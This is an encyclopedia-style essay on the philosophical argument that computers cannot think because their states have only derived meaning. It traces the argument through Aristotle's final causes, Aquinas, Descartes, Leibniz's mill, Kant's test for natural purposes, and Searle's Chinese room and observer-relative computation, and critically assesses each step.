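# Can computers be smarter than humans if they cannot think? The final-cause argument about meaning

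## The argument and the terms it uses

The final-cause argument about meaning is an argument in the philosophy of mind that computers cannot think, and so cannot be smarter than humans. It starts from a contrast between two ways of having meaning. The hands of a watch mean three o'clock because people read them that way, whereas a person's thought that it is three o'clock seems to have its meaning without anyone reading it. Defenders of the argument say that a computer's states have meaning in the way the watch's hands do, and a brain's states in the way the thought does. Some explain the difference by saying that a living thing has a purpose of its own, while a machine has only the purpose its maker or user gave it. Philosophers who follow Aristotle call this kind of purpose a final cause. The part of the argument about meaning owes much of its modern form to the American philosopher John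 Searle, who published his best-known attack on the idea that programs can think in 1980.

Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Thinking requires states with intrinsic meaning, which is meaning that a state has whether or not anyone interprets it.
2. A computer's states have only derived meaning, which is meaning that a thing has because someone uses or interprets it that way.
3. So computers do not think.
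4. Whatever is smarter than a human must think.
5. So no computer can be smarter than a human.

Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2, and step 5 from steps 3 and 4, so a critic has to reject step 1, 2 or 4. Because step 5 uses the word "can", step 2 has to be true of any computer that anyone could build, by virtue of what a computer is. Inspecting every computer that now exists would not support the argument.

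### Who holds which step

No single known text contains the whole chain. It is a reconstruction from several authors, and they would not all sign each other's steps.

The neurosurgeon Michael Egnor states step 1 most plainly in *Neurosurgeon Outlines Why Machines Can’t Think* (2018). He borrows the claim that every thought is about something from Franz Brentano, a nineteenth-century German philosopher, and adds that no material object is inherently about anything. Taken strictly, this applies to brains as well as computers, and Egnor does in fact contrast mind with matter. Anyone who thinks brain states have intrinsic meaning can therefore accept his premise about computers but not about brains.

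Step 2 has the most defenders. Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, argued that a physical process counts as computation only relative to someone who treats it as such. Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, a paper on Google DeepMind's website, calls symbolic computation a "mapmaker-dependent description", and Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, trace the same idea through several decades of earlier work. Both 2026 papers aim at a conclusion about consciousness, but the argument here takes from them the premise about symbols. That premise is disputed. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) sets out a rival view on which a system could have a computational property through its own organisation, without an observer.

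Egnor accepts step 3 without reservation. The philosopher Alva Noë, in *Rage against the machine* (2024), goes further and denies that computers compute. Searle is more careful. Bishop and Nasuto quote his 1980 statement that a machine could think if it had causal powers equivalent to those of a brain. He argues against the idea that running the right program is enough. "Computer" in the five steps therefore has to mean a machine whose thinking, if it had any, would come from the program it runs.

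Writers seldom argue for step 4; they usually build it into the word "intelligence". According to Public Discourse (2025), the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas held that the core expression of intelligence is the act of understanding. On the same principle, Landgrebe and Smith, in *Intelligence. And what computers still can't do*, deny that language models have any intelligence, because the models do not understand the texts they receive or produce. Briggs, in *The Limitations Of AI*, draws a comparison with cars, which travel much faster than people, though few conclude that a car is a kind of animal. The comparison can also support the opposite conclusion, since a car is faster than a runner although it has no legs. Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"*, rejects the emphasis on inner processes and holds that the danger of artificial intelligence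 lies in its behaviour.

Hibbard was answering Searle's review of *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on machines that would surpass human minds. Searle wrote that such machines would have "literally speaking, no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency", which amounts to step 5. Noë made a similar claim in *Artificial Intelligence, Really, Is Pseudo-Intelligence* (2014), an essay on New Hampshire Public Radio's website. He was not worried about machines smarter than people because nobody had yet made a machine that was smart at all. His claim is weaker than step 5 because it covers only machines up to 2014.

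### Derived and intrinsic meaning

Philosophers use the word intentionality for the property of being about something, which has little to do with intending. Beliefs and sentences have it, but pebbles do not. In *Substance, teleology, and intentionality*, Feser (2023) distinguishes two kinds of meaning. The sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" is about a tower, while the string "gjaargrvma" is about nothing. Yet taken by themselves, the marks in the sentence have no more meaning than the marks in the string. The sentence gets its meaning from English usage, so its meaning is derived. A speaker uses the sentence to express a thought, but nobody uses the thought to express a further thought, so Feser, following Searle, concludes that the thought has its meaning built in.

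A common reason to believe that some meaning is built in is the threat of a regress, which *Jochen's intentional automata* (2016), a post on a blog about consciousness, describes. The meaning of books, words and pictures is easy to explain, because an author or an audience interprets them. But this leaves the meaning of the interpreter's own mental states unexplained. If those states needed an interpreter too, the explanation would never end. The regress is a fair reason to think that meaning has to start somewhere, but not that it can start only in brains.

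Searle also uses the term "as-if intentionality" for cases where talk of meaning is only a convenience, and he does not count it as intentionality at all. For example, people say that dark clouds "mean" rain because they have noticed that the two go together. The term matters for computers because many of a computer's states also go together with things in the world, and a defender of step 2 will say that these states have no more meaning than the clouds do.

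A watch face shows how much of derived meaning is convention. Suppose a dial has no numerals, its short hand points right, and its long hand points straight up. Anyone who grew up with ordinary watches would read three o'clock. Someone used to clocks whose short hand goes round once in twenty-four hours would read six. If local watchmakers used the long hand for hours and the short one for minutes, it would mean roughly a quarter past twelve. People who had never divided the day into hours would see a disc with two rods on it. The gears are the same in every case, and no fact about them settles which reading is correct.

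Convention does not fully explain how a watch tells the time, though. The short hand of an ordinary watch goes round twice a day whether or not anyone looks, which is a physical regularity like the one between clouds and rain. People treat the position of the hands as a statement of the time, which can be right or wrong. A stopped watch is wrong only because people use it to tell the time.

The wider term for this kind of dependence is observer-relative. A feature is observer-relative if a thing has it only in relation to people who treat the thing in a certain way, and observer-independent if the thing has it regardless. *consciousness, information theory, and brain bugs* (2013) quotes Searle's everyday examples, in which mountains and tectonic plates are observer-independent, while marriage, property and money are observer-relative. A banknote is printed paper that is money because people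 accept it as money. Observer-relative facts are still facts, and one person cannot change them at will. The novelist John C. Wright remarks in *Final Cause, or, Hammers and Letters in a Lifeless Universe* that a handyman who testified in court that his sledgehammer was a prybar would be committing perjury.

Syntax is the formal shape of symbols and the rules for handling them, and semantics is what the symbols mean. A librarian who shelves books in an alphabet she cannot read, by matching the shapes on their spines to a chart, is using only syntax. Egnor illustrates the difference with a word processor. The same machine and program can type "broccoli tastes good" and "broccoli tastes bad", and he infers that computation is blind to meaning. The example doesn't establish this, because the two sentences put different characters into the machine's memory, so its states are not identical, and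 one human brain can likewise think both thoughts. The example does show that a word processor works the same way whichever opinion is typed, but it doesn't settle whether any program could have states with a meaning of their own. Step 2 requires that no program could.

Noë's 2014 essay compares computers to clocks. "Clocks may keep time," he writes, "but they don't know what time it is." Strictly speaking, he adds, people use clocks to tell time. He says the same of Watson, the IBM system that had beaten human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. In his view, Watson answered no questions and took part in no contest; people used it to play the game. Hardly anyone will dispute the remark about clocks, but the claim about Watson is easier to doubt. Unlike a clock, Watson produced output that varied with the wording of a question, and a sceptic may wonder whether enough such differences would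 amount to knowing something. Noë therefore needs a reason why no amount of added machinery would help, and he appeals to living things. Even an amoeba, he says, seeks nourishment and makes itself, and in making itself it "introduces meaning into the universe".

### Where the final cause enters

Noë does not use Aristotle's vocabulary, but his amoeba plays the same role in his argument as a final cause does in the Aristotelian version. Aristotle held that a full explanation of a thing names four causes, each a different kind of answer to why it is as it is. Lyceum Institute's *The Soul and the Machine* gives the causes of a chair as the carpenter, the form of a chair, the wood, and the purpose of having a place to sit. The table applies the four causes to a watch and an acorn.

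| Cause | Question | Watch | Acorn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | What does it consist of? | Brass, steel and glass | A plant embryo with a store of food |
| Formal | What makes it this kind of thing? | An arrangement of gears that turns the hands at a steady rate | The organisation of a young oak |
| Efficient | What brought it about? | The watchmaker | The parent tree |
| Final | What is it for? | Telling the time | Growing into an oak |

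Telling the time is an imposed end because a watch has it only from the people who make and wear watches. Growing into an oak is an intrinsic end, which belongs to the acorn by its own nature and requires neither awareness nor a plan. In *Aristotle's Revenge*, Feser warns against the habit of inferring design from purpose, since a vine tends toward certain activities although it is not an artifact.

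Aristotelians trace the two sorts of end to two sorts of form. A substantial form makes a thing a single natural whole with powers and ends of its own. An accidental form is an arrangement imposed by someone on things that already have their own natures. Feser's example is a hammock that Tarzan ties out of living vines. The vines still root and climb as vines do, and the hammock keeps its shape only as long as Tarzan reties and prunes it. A watch is like the hammock because its steel behaves as it would in any other object.

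From here Feser draws a parallel with meaning. Having an end and having a meaning are both ways of being directed at something, the acorn at the oak and the thought at the Eiffel Tower. In natural things and in thoughts the directedness is built in, and in artifacts and sentences it is on loan. The support this lends to step 2 comes out more clearly as three claims:

- A thing's states can have intrinsic meaning only if the thing has an intrinsic end.
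- A computer has only imposed ends.
- A human being has an intrinsic end, and the brain is an organ of that human being.

Step 2 follows from the claim about what intrinsic meaning requires and the claim about computers. The claim about human beings exempts the brain from that conclusion, which the watch comparison did not do. A brain is also a lump of matter in which one event follows another, so unless neurons differ from gears in some relevant way, the reasoning that rules out meaning in a watch would also rule it out in a brain. Wright draws the line in the same place as Noë. In *The Cabinet of Wisdom X Final Questions about Finality*, he says that an amoeba's acts show final cause and that an amoeba can be harmed, whereas a machine can only break.

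The weak point is the claim that meaning requires an intrinsic end. Feser supports it with a parallel, which does not prove it. By his own account, a vine has an intrinsic end but no mental properties, so having such an end is not enough for meaning. For the argument to work, such an end must be necessary, and a person could accept everything Aristotle says about acorns and still ask why it is. Searle reaches step 2 from the role of the observer, without final causes. A defender can therefore drop the Aristotelian support and keep the step, but then has to find another reason to exempt brains.

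### The factory question

Suppose a factory builds a human brain, atom by atom, to match a living woman's brain in every physical respect. Philosophers call this a physical duplicate, meaning that it is physically the same as the original at a given moment but may have a different history. The factory puts the brain in an equally exact copy of her body, which then asks for water. Does this brain have a final cause of its own, or only the one its manufacturers had in mind?

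Either answer to the question threatens step 2 through its support from purposes. If the factory brain has an end of its own, then something made on a production line to somebody else's specification can have intrinsic ends. "People made it for their own purposes" is then not a sufficient reason to deny that a computer has states with intrinsic meaning, and the defender must point to something else that the computer lacks. If the factory brain has only an imposed end, then by the requirement of an intrinsic end its states mean nothing in themselves, even though they match the woman's states atom for atom, so she thinks that she is thirsty but her duplicate does not. The meaning of her thoughts would then depend on something other than the present physical state of her brain, and the defender has to say what that is.

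People readily accept this kind of difference in tools. Wright imagines a lifeless universe in which blind processes happen to produce an exact copy of a sledgehammer from a shed in Minnesota, down to the scratches and the maker's mark. He holds that the one in the shed is a tool and the copy is a mere object, although no material property distinguishes them. A hammer's end is imposed on it, so it is unsurprising that a material copy lacks that end. An intrinsic end is supposed to belong to a thing by its own nature, so it is much harder to accept that an exact copy would lack it.

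Biology offers a way to speak of purposes without Aristotle. On this approach, a heart's proper function is to pump blood because earlier hearts pumped blood and their owners survived to leave descendants with hearts. Teleosemantics is the family of theories that explain what a state means by its proper function, much as one might explain what a smoke alarm's beep means by the purpose for which manufacturers kept the design. These theories tie purpose to the history of a kind of thing, so they too have trouble with a brain newly made in a factory, which has no ancestors.

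## Natural purposes, made things and clocks, from Aristotle to Kant

Aristotle's *Physics*, from the fourth century BC, contains an account of natural purposes that does not depend on evolution. In the second book, he sorts things by where their changes start. Animals, plants and the simple bodies (earth, fire, air and water) move, grow or alter, and come to rest, from a source within themselves. A bed has such a source only because it is made of wood or some other natural material, not because it is a bed. If pushed out of a window, it would fall just as a heap of the same planks would.

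Aristotle clarifies this definition with the case of a doctor who cures himself. The source of the man's recovery is inside him, but he recovers as a patient and cures as a doctor, and it is a coincidence that one man is both. Aristotle therefore requires that the source of change belong to a thing because of what the thing is. He grants that some made things can cause changes in themselves in the way the doctor does. A present-day Aristotelian can say the same of a computer that runs for weeks untouched and restarts itself after a fault. On this view, the computer does so because engineers arranged its metal and silicon that way, not because metal or silicon does this by nature.

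### The buried bed and the shipbuilder's art

The best-known illustration of the division comes from Antiphon, one of the thinkers Aristotle argues against. If someone buried a wooden bed and the rotting wood sent up a shoot, the shoot would be wood, not a bed. Antiphon concluded that a thing's real nature is its material and that the arrangement of the material is incidental. Aristotle accepts the observation about beds but not the general conclusion, since "man is born from man, but not bed from bed." Human form passes from parent to child, so a human being's form is more properly called its nature than its flesh is.

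The buried bed has limits as a test for telling natural things from artifacts. Mules are usually sterile, and nobody concludes that a mule is an artifact. A machine that assembled copies of itself would reproduce, although people had designed the first one. The example shows that a bed's shape plays no part in what the wood does when left alone, which is narrower than a general rule about reproduction.

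A thing can have an inner source of change without having a purpose, so Aristotle argues for purpose separately, in the eighth chapter. He starts with a difficulty he connects with the earlier philosopher Empedocles. Rain falls because vapour cools, and the corn happens to grow as a result. Nobody thinks rain falls in order to spoil the grain on a threshing floor. Perhaps, then, front teeth grow sharp and molars broad by the same kind of necessity, and only happen to suit eating. On this view, creatures whose parts happened to suit them survived, while others, such as Empedocles' oxen with human faces, perished.

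Aristotle replies that teeth grow this way always or nearly always, whereas coincidences are rare, and that whatever is not a coincidence must be for an end. The last premise is the weak one, because regular causes can produce a regular result without serving any end. And if the lucky survivors passed their parts on to their young, suitable teeth would become usual. Aristotle's statement of the difficulty leaves out inheritance, which Darwin's theory supplied.

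Aristotle holds that nature can fail, just as a grammarian can make a slip in writing or a doctor can pour out the wrong dose. He describes monstrous births as failures in a purposive effort. On his view, a deformed calf, unlike a stopped watch, has gone wrong regardless of what people wanted from it. Beliefs can also be wrong, so someone who hopes to explain meaning by purpose has a reason to begin with natural purposes, which already include a standard that a thing can fail to meet.

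He also rejects the objection that purpose requires somebody to deliberate. Art does not deliberate, he says, and if the art of shipbuilding were in the wood, the wood would produce ships by nature. Timber would then grow into a ship as an acorn grows into an oak. His best illustration of nature is the doctor who treats himself, because the one who acts is also the one who benefits. But as Aristotle warned earlier, the two coincide in nature because of what the thing is, whereas in the doctor they coincide by luck.

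In the remark about the wood, Aristotle distinguishes a ship from an oak by where the art is located. Elsewhere he stresses where a thing comes from, saying that no artificial product has in itself the source of its own production. He did not need to choose between these criteria, because every animal he knew of had both a natural origin and an inner source of change. The factory-built brain would have an inner source of change but not a natural origin.

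### Aquinas on arrows, clocks and gold

In the thirteenth century Thomas Aquinas adopted Aristotle's division between natural and artificial things. His *Commentary on the Physics* repeats that a nature is a principle of motion and rest in the thing to which it primarily belongs. He explained the division by the things' forms, which are substantial in an oak and accidental in a bed.

Aquinas disagrees with Aristotle about whether purposes in nature need a mind behind them. Aristotle found purpose in spiders' webs and the roots of plants without assuming a planner. Aquinas uses similar evidence in the Fifth Way, the last of his five proofs of God's existence in the *Summa Theologica*. He argues that natural bodies have no intelligence, yet they act always or nearly always in the same way, so as to obtain the best result. They therefore do not reach their ends by chance. But a thing without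 intelligence cannot move towards an end unless an intelligent being directs it, as an archer directs an arrow. Aquinas concludes that some intelligent being directs all natural things, and he identifies this being with God.

The translation of one Latin word, *intentione*, affects how much Aquinas's proof assumes. In an older English version, natural bodies reach their ends "designedly", which nearly puts a designer in the premise. Weigel (2024), in *Notes on Finality in Aquinas's Fifth Way*, translates the word as "by a tendency". On that reading, Aquinas still has to argue that someone directs the tendency, and an Aristotelian can accept the tendency without inferring a director.

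The arrow is a problem for anyone who thinks natural ends are intrinsic. An arrow flies at the target because an archer aimed it, so its end is imposed. If acorns are like arrows, God imposes every end in nature, and an acorn differs from a watch only in who made it. Aquinas has an answer in his comment on the shipbuilding passage, where he says that nature is the design of a divine art "implanted in things", in the translation given in *Natural Final Causality and Providence in Aquinas*. He compares this to a shipbuilder who could give timbers the power to move themselves into the shape of a ship. The archer only pushes the arrow, whereas God gives the acorn a nature that makes it grow as it does.

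Gaine, in *God is an Artificer*, argues against Feser's claim that natural objects are not a kind of artefact. He quotes Aquinas, who says natural things are "in a certain way the artefacts of God himself". A human craftsman works on material that already exists and can give it an accidental form. God, on Gaine's reading, gives a thing its whole being, including a substantial form and an intrinsic end. If Aquinas is right, a thing can have an end of its own even though its maker had a purpose for it, which is a problem for a simple version of the final-cause argument. Its defender has to rely on a limit to what human makers can do.

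Aquinas mentions clocks in *Whether choice is to be found in irrational animals*, the second article of question 13 in part I-II of the *Summa*. He considers a hound that follows a stag to a crossroads, sniffs at two of the roads, finds no scent, and runs down the third without sniffing, as if it had reasoned by elimination. Aquinas denies that it reasoned. He says that an arrow flies straight as though it had reason to steer it, and that clocks and all other machines people make also move as though they had reason. In each case the order comes from the reason of whoever set the thing in motion. Natural things are related to God's art as artificial things are to human art, so the hound's cleverness is evidence of God's reason and not of its own. He adds as evidence that animals of the same nature always act in the same way.

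Many people now say something similar about clever computers, that the intelligence on display belongs to the programmers. But the passage supports step 2 of the argument less than it may seem to. Aquinas likens the dog to the clock only in that both lack reason and choice. He also says that an animal has appetites, and that its senses and imagination offer it things to pursue. A dog that smells a stag is presumably aware of something, and Aquinas would not say that of a clock. So even if an animal lacks reason as a clock does, it doesn't follow that it also lacks any meaning of its own.

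Aquinas's discussion of honest trade clarifies how far the limit on human makers extends. *Whether a sale is rendered unlawful through a fault in the thing sold* (part II-II, question 77, article 2) includes the objection that chemically produced gold does every job for which people need gold, so selling it as gold cheats nobody. Aquinas answers that the sale does cheat the buyer if the product lacks the true nature of gold. He believed that real gold, unlike the counterfeit, makes people joyful and helps against certain illnesses, and that it stays pure for longer. But if alchemists did produce real gold, they could lawfully sell it as genuine, because nothing prevents art from using natural causes to produce "natural and true effects".

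The remark is a concession in a discussion of fraud, so it should not be given too much weight. The Latin conditional is in the form used for something contrary to fact or unlikely. Tarrant observes in *Between Aquinas and Eymerich* that Aquinas seldom mentioned alchemy and never directly addressed whether it was legitimate. Still, the concession clearly rests on the principle that a lump of metal is gold if it has the nature of gold, which shows in what it can do, even if it was made in a workshop.

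Aquinas also applies the principle to living things. In *Whether the substantial form of the bread remains in this sacrament*, he writes that art can make something with a substantial form, "as frogs and serpents can be produced by art". Medieval writers commonly believed that some animals arise from rotting matter, so on their view a person could produce frogs by arranging the right conditions. Art does this by using the powers of nature. A baker mixes flour and water, and fire turns the dough into bread, which Aquinas counts as having a substantial form. When discussing which water may be used for baptism, he gives the more general rule that art cannot give a substantial form, except perhaps by applying the proper natural agent to the proper material, as when someone puts fire to fuel.

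Scholars disagree about where this puts the line between artifacts and natural wholes. Marmodoro and Page (2016), in *Aquinas on Forms, Substances and Artifacts*, report that most take Aquinas to hold that no artifact is a substance, meaning a thing with a substantial form. Michael Rota disagrees, citing the frogs produced by magicians. Eleonore Stump proposes that a substance is a whole whose powers are more than the sum of the powers its parts have outside it. Marmodoro and Page object that a computer would pass this test, as would a compass. Feser's criterion is that a substance has an intrinsic final cause and an artifact an extrinsic one. Marmodoro and Page find it unclear what this implies about frogs that a magician has produced for his own ends.

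They themselves propose that in a substance the form alone is responsible for what the whole and every part are. A table is not a substance by this test, because its wood would be wood anyway. A computer seems to fail for the same reason, since its copper and silicon are what they are whether or not anybody builds a computer from them. Chip makers do use natural causes, and the silicon crystals they grow are as genuine as Aquinas's bread. But those crystals have the nature of silicon, which includes conducting current under some conditions and not others, and nothing in that nature favours adding up a payroll over running a washing machine. An Aristotelian can therefore accept that something people make can have an intrinsic end and still deny that computers have one.

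### Physics without purposes

Aquinas used the clock as a comparison, but some seventeenth-century philosophers took it as a description of how bodies work. Thomas Hobbes opens *Leviathan* (1651) by defining life as a motion of limbs that begins in some principal part within, and asks why automata, which move themselves by springs and wheels as a watch does, should not have an artificial life. He calls the heart a spring, the nerves strings and the joints wheels. His definition resembles Aristotle's inner source of motion but does not require that the source belong to the thing by its nature, so a wound-up watch satisfies it. In *De Corpore* (1655) he allows final causes only in things that have sense and will, and adds that even there the final cause is an efficient one. On this view, a man goes to the well because his desire for a drink moves him, not because the future drink pulls him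 there. In the same book Hobbes describes reasoning as computation, by which he means adding and subtracting.

René Descartes had a more cautious reason for leaving purposes out of physics. In the Fourth Meditation (1641) he calls the search for final causes useless in physics because it would be rash to think he could discover God's purposes, though he does not deny that God has them. In the *Principles of Philosophy* (1644) he draws a conclusion that Aristotle would have rejected: it is as natural for a clock with suitable wheels to tell the time as for a tree from a given seed to produce its fruit, because both follow from the arrangement of the parts and the laws of motion.

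Descartes treats the difference between working and failing most directly in the Sixth Meditation. A badly made clock that tells the wrong time obeys the laws of nature as exactly as a good one. People who say that it departs from its nature are comparing it with what its maker wanted, and Descartes holds that this comparison is in their thought and not in the clock. He says the same of a human body with dropsy, an illness in which the patient is thirsty although drinking will do harm. Considered merely as a body, it is not failing at anything. He calls the misleading thirst a true error of nature only when he considers the mind united with the body.

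So Descartes removes from bodies the standard that Aristotle had found in the deformed calf. On his view, a human being still differs from a clock because a human being has an immaterial mind. But a defender of the final-cause argument who accepts this physics can no longer say that the brain, as a living organ, has an end which a computer lacks. Descartes did deny that machines could think, but he appealed to what they could do. In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637) he predicted that no machine would ever reply sensibly to whatever people said to it, as even the dullest human beings can. A computer's performance could refute that prediction, but not step 2.

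### Leibniz's mill

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz accepted that bodies work mechanically but argued that mechanism could never explain perception. In section 17 of the *Monadology* (1714), he imagines a machine whose structure makes it think, feel and perceive, enlarged in proportion until a person could walk into it as into a mill. The visitor would find parts pushing one another and nothing that would explain a perception. Leibniz concludes that perception belongs to simple substances, meaning souls and other things without parts, and not to anything composite. He uses "perception" for any state, conscious or not, in which one thing represents many, so the argument applies to meaning as well as experience.

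One could reply that the visitor may not recognise what he sees, just as someone walking among the enlarged parts of a real mill might not realise that it grinds corn. Leibniz can answer that this person could work it out, because the shape and motion of the stones entail that the corn between them will break. But no list of shapes and motions seems to entail that anything represents anything. The disagreement is then over whether the machine lacks representation or the visitor does not know enough to recognise it. Leibniz needs the machine to lack it, and the walk through the mill does not establish that.

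Even if it did, the mill, like the watch comparison, would not separate computers from brains, because a visitor inside an enlarged brain would also see parts acting on other parts. Leibniz accepted this because he did not think brains perceive either.

Leibniz kept final causes and distinguished organisms from artifacts. He held that souls act by final causes and bodies by efficient ones, in a harmony that God arranged in advance. In section 64 of the Monadology, he calls a living body a divine machine. He argues that the tooth of a brass wheel has parts that are just brass and show no sign of what the wheel is for, whereas a living body is a machine even in its smallest parts, without end. Biology has confirmed some of this, since organs consist of cells and cells contain working parts of their own. But the series does end, because the carbon atoms in a cell are no more specialised for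 life than the atoms in a cog are for telling the time. The difference between organisms and artifacts is therefore one of degree.

### Kant's watch

Immanuel Kant looked for the contrast in how the parts of a thing come to exist. The second part of his *Critique of Judgement* (1790) deals with the role of ends in natural science and in our understanding of nature, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Aesthetics and Teleology*. In section 64, he first describes a natural purpose as a thing that is "cause and effect of itself". A tree produces other trees of its species. It also produces itself, by converting what it takes in into its own material. Its parts also sustain one another. For example, the branches produce leaves, which in turn sustain the branches.

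In section 65, Kant turns this into a test with two requirements. The first is that the parts are possible only through their relation to the whole. A watch meets this requirement because each wheel is there for the sake of the others. The second is that the parts produce one another, so that each is both cause and effect of the others' form. A watch fails this requirement because one wheel moves another but does not produce it. The cause of the whole also lies outside the watch, in someone who had an idea of it. This is why, he says, a watch does not replace a missing part, repair itself or make other watches out of unorganised matter. A machine has only the power to move, while an organised being also has a formative power, which it passes on to materials that lack it.

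The table sets out Kant's test as a series of questions and applies it to an ordinary computer.

| Question | Watch | Tree | Computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is each part there for the sake of the others? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Do the parts produce one another? | No, a watchmaker produces them | Yes | No, factories produce them |
| Can it replace or repair its own parts? | No | Within limits | It can restore lost data but not a burnt-out chip |
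| Can it organise raw matter into another of its kind? | No | Yes, through its seeds | No, it can only copy programs to machines that people have built |
| Does its form come from someone else's idea of it? | Yes | No | Yes |

Present computers clearly fail Kant's test for a natural purpose. A machine designed to grow its own parts, replace them as they wore out and build others like itself from ore and sand would be harder to classify. Its parts would produce one another, which Kant said the parts of a watch do not do. Yet he also requires that a natural purpose be possible without the ideas of a rational being outside it, and the first such machine would owe its form to engineers. Kant's examples meet both requirements or neither, so they don't settle the case of a designed machine that maintains itself as a tree does. Passing the test would not be enough for meaning anyway, just as Feser's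 vine showed that having intrinsic ends is not enough.

Kant also limits what the test can establish. The heading of section 65 in J. H. Bernard's translation is "Things regarded as natural purposes are organised beings", and "regarded as" is deliberate. At the end of the section he says that the concept of a natural purpose is regulative and not constitutive, meaning that it guides the study of organisms but does not give knowledge of what they are. An anatomist who asks what a valve is for will discover more than one who refuses to ask, which justifies the question without proving that anything in nature aims at an end. Kant had already said in the preface that the concept judgement in general supplies gives "no cognition of a thing" and serves only as a rule for judgement itself.

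Kant's best-known remark on the subject, in section 75, has the same limit. He calls it absurd for human beings to hope for another Newton who would explain even a blade of grass by natural laws that no purpose had ordered, but he immediately adds that it would be presumptuous to claim that nature contains no such explanation. The final-cause argument requires organisms to actually have intrinsic ends, since the meaning of a person's thoughts is supposed to depend on those ends. Kant gives a defender of the argument a clear way to tell a watch from a tree, but he doesn't establish that the tree really has an end.

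## Searle's case that computation depends on an observer, 1980 to 2026

Searle defended a version of step 2 without appealing to final causes. He gave two arguments that are easy to confuse, and a reply that refutes one may not refute the other. In the Chinese room argument of 1980, he granted that a computer follows a program but denied that following a program is enough for understanding. In 1990 he withdrew that concession and argued that a computer follows a program only in the sense that people treat its electrical activity as following one.

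### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) used as his example programs by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets one burned to a crisp, and storms out of the restaurant without paying. People who are asked whether he ate it say no, although that isn't stated in the story. Schank's machines could give the same kind of answer by using stored information about restaurants. Supporters of what Searle calls strong AI, the view that the right program is all there is to having a mind, concluded that such a machine literally understands the story.

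To test this, Searle imagines running the program himself. He sits in a locked room and knows no Chinese. People outside give him three batches of Chinese writing, along with rules in English for matching symbols by their shapes. He doesn't know that the batches are information about restaurants, a story and some questions, or that the symbols he hands back are answers. The rules are so good that his answers look like a native speaker's. He also answers questions about stories in English, and people outside find both sets of answers equally good. Yet he understands only the English stories. A computer running the program has nothing that he lacks, so running the program does not make it understand Chinese either.

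Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, restated the argument for readers of *Scientific American* as three axioms and a conclusion:

1. Computer programs are formal (syntactic).
2. Human minds have mental contents (semantics).
3. Syntax by itself neither constitutes semantics nor suffices for it.
4. So programs neither constitute minds nor suffice for them.

The room is meant to support the third axiom. Searle adds that he has not tried to prove that "a computer cannot think". He says that brains think, and that they are computers in a trivial sense because a computer can simulate them at some level. He denies only that anything thinks solely because it runs a program. Step 2 is the stronger claim that a computer's states have only derived meaning. To reach it from Searle's conclusion, a defender has to add that nothing else about a computer, such as its wiring or its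 connections to the world, gives its states a meaning of their own.

In the same issue, the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland attacked the third axiom with a parody. When James Clerk Maxwell proposed in the 1860s that light consists of electromagnetic waves, a sceptic could have waved a magnet in a dark room, seen no light, and declared the theory false. The magnet was producing waves, but at far too low a frequency to be visible. The Churchlands suggested that the Chinese room may likewise be too slow and simple for its understanding to be noticeable. Searle answered that light and electromagnetism are physical phenomena with causal powers, whereas formal symbols have no physical powers of their own. The parody weakens the inference from "nobody can find understanding here" to "there is none", though it does not show that the room understands Chinese. Searle's answer also relies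 on a view of symbols that the Chinese room does not establish and that he argued for separately in the same year.

### The systems reply and the robot reply

According to the systems reply, which Searle heard at Berkeley, the man does not understand Chinese, but the larger system does, and he is only one part of it, along with the rule book, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and the symbols, do all the calculations in his head, and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese.

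Defenders of the reply can say that the man now contains two subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle objects that the two are not even remotely alike, because the English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which. He says the only reason to credit the Chinese subsystem with understanding is that it produces the right answers, and whether right answers are enough is the point in dispute. But Searle describes the Chinese subsystem as it seems to the man, and defenders of the reply deny that this shows what it understands. Each side can therefore accuse the other of assuming what it has to prove. The room does establish that someone can run a program for understanding Chinese without coming to understand Chinese. This is weaker than the third axiom, which also covers any system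 that running the program may produce.

Searle also objects that the systems reply would put minds in too many places. At some level of description, he says, his stomach processes information and runs any number of programs, yet nobody thinks it understands anything. He did not emphasize this point in 1980, but it anticipates his 1990 argument.

Proponents of the robot reply concede that a sealed room understands nothing and propose connecting it to the world. If the computer were inside a robot with a television camera and moving limbs, its symbols might be about the things that caused them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, Searle responds by imagining himself and his room inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the legs, but he still understands nothing except the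 rules. Bishop and Nasuto also quote Searle's point in the 1980 paper that people who make this reply tacitly concede that thinking is more than handling formal symbols.

The further point is a fair objection to strong AI, but it doesn't support step 2. Someone who thinks that cameras and limbs could supply meaning can give up strong AI and still deny that all computers have only derived meaning. So a defender of step 2 needs the other half of Searle's answer, which relies on the ignorance of the man inside. That ignorance is weak evidence about the robot, because a woman can see even though no cell in her visual cortex knows that its signals come from her eyes.

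### From syntax to physics

Searle presented the second argument, *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, as an address to the American Philosophical Association. He calls it "a different argument from the Chinese Room Argument" and says he should have seen it ten years earlier. In 1980 he had argued that semantics is not intrinsic to syntax. He now argues that syntax is not intrinsic to physics:

1. The textbook definition of computation is in terms of manipulating symbols.
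2. No physical feature makes something a symbol, or makes two things the same symbol.
3. So people assign computation to physical systems and do not discover it in them.
4. So nobody could discover that a brain, or anything else, is intrinsically a digital computer.

For his second premise, Searle draws on defenders of the computer model of the mind, who often say that the hardware does not matter. The philosopher Ned Block described logic gates built from cats, mice and cheese, and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn mentioned pigeons that peck out the steps of a computation. Searle contrasts computers with carburettors, which can be made of brass or steel. A carburettor has to have certain physical effects, which is why nobody proposes to make one out of pigeons. A computer, he says, needs only states that someone can count as 0s and 1s.

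Searle accepts that nature contains patterns, and that researchers might even discover events in a brain with the same structure as a text editor running on a computer. But he argues that saying the brain is computing claims more than that the pattern exists. He compares this to finding natural objects shaped like chairs. People could sit on them, but the objects were not functioning as chairs until somebody used or regarded them that way.

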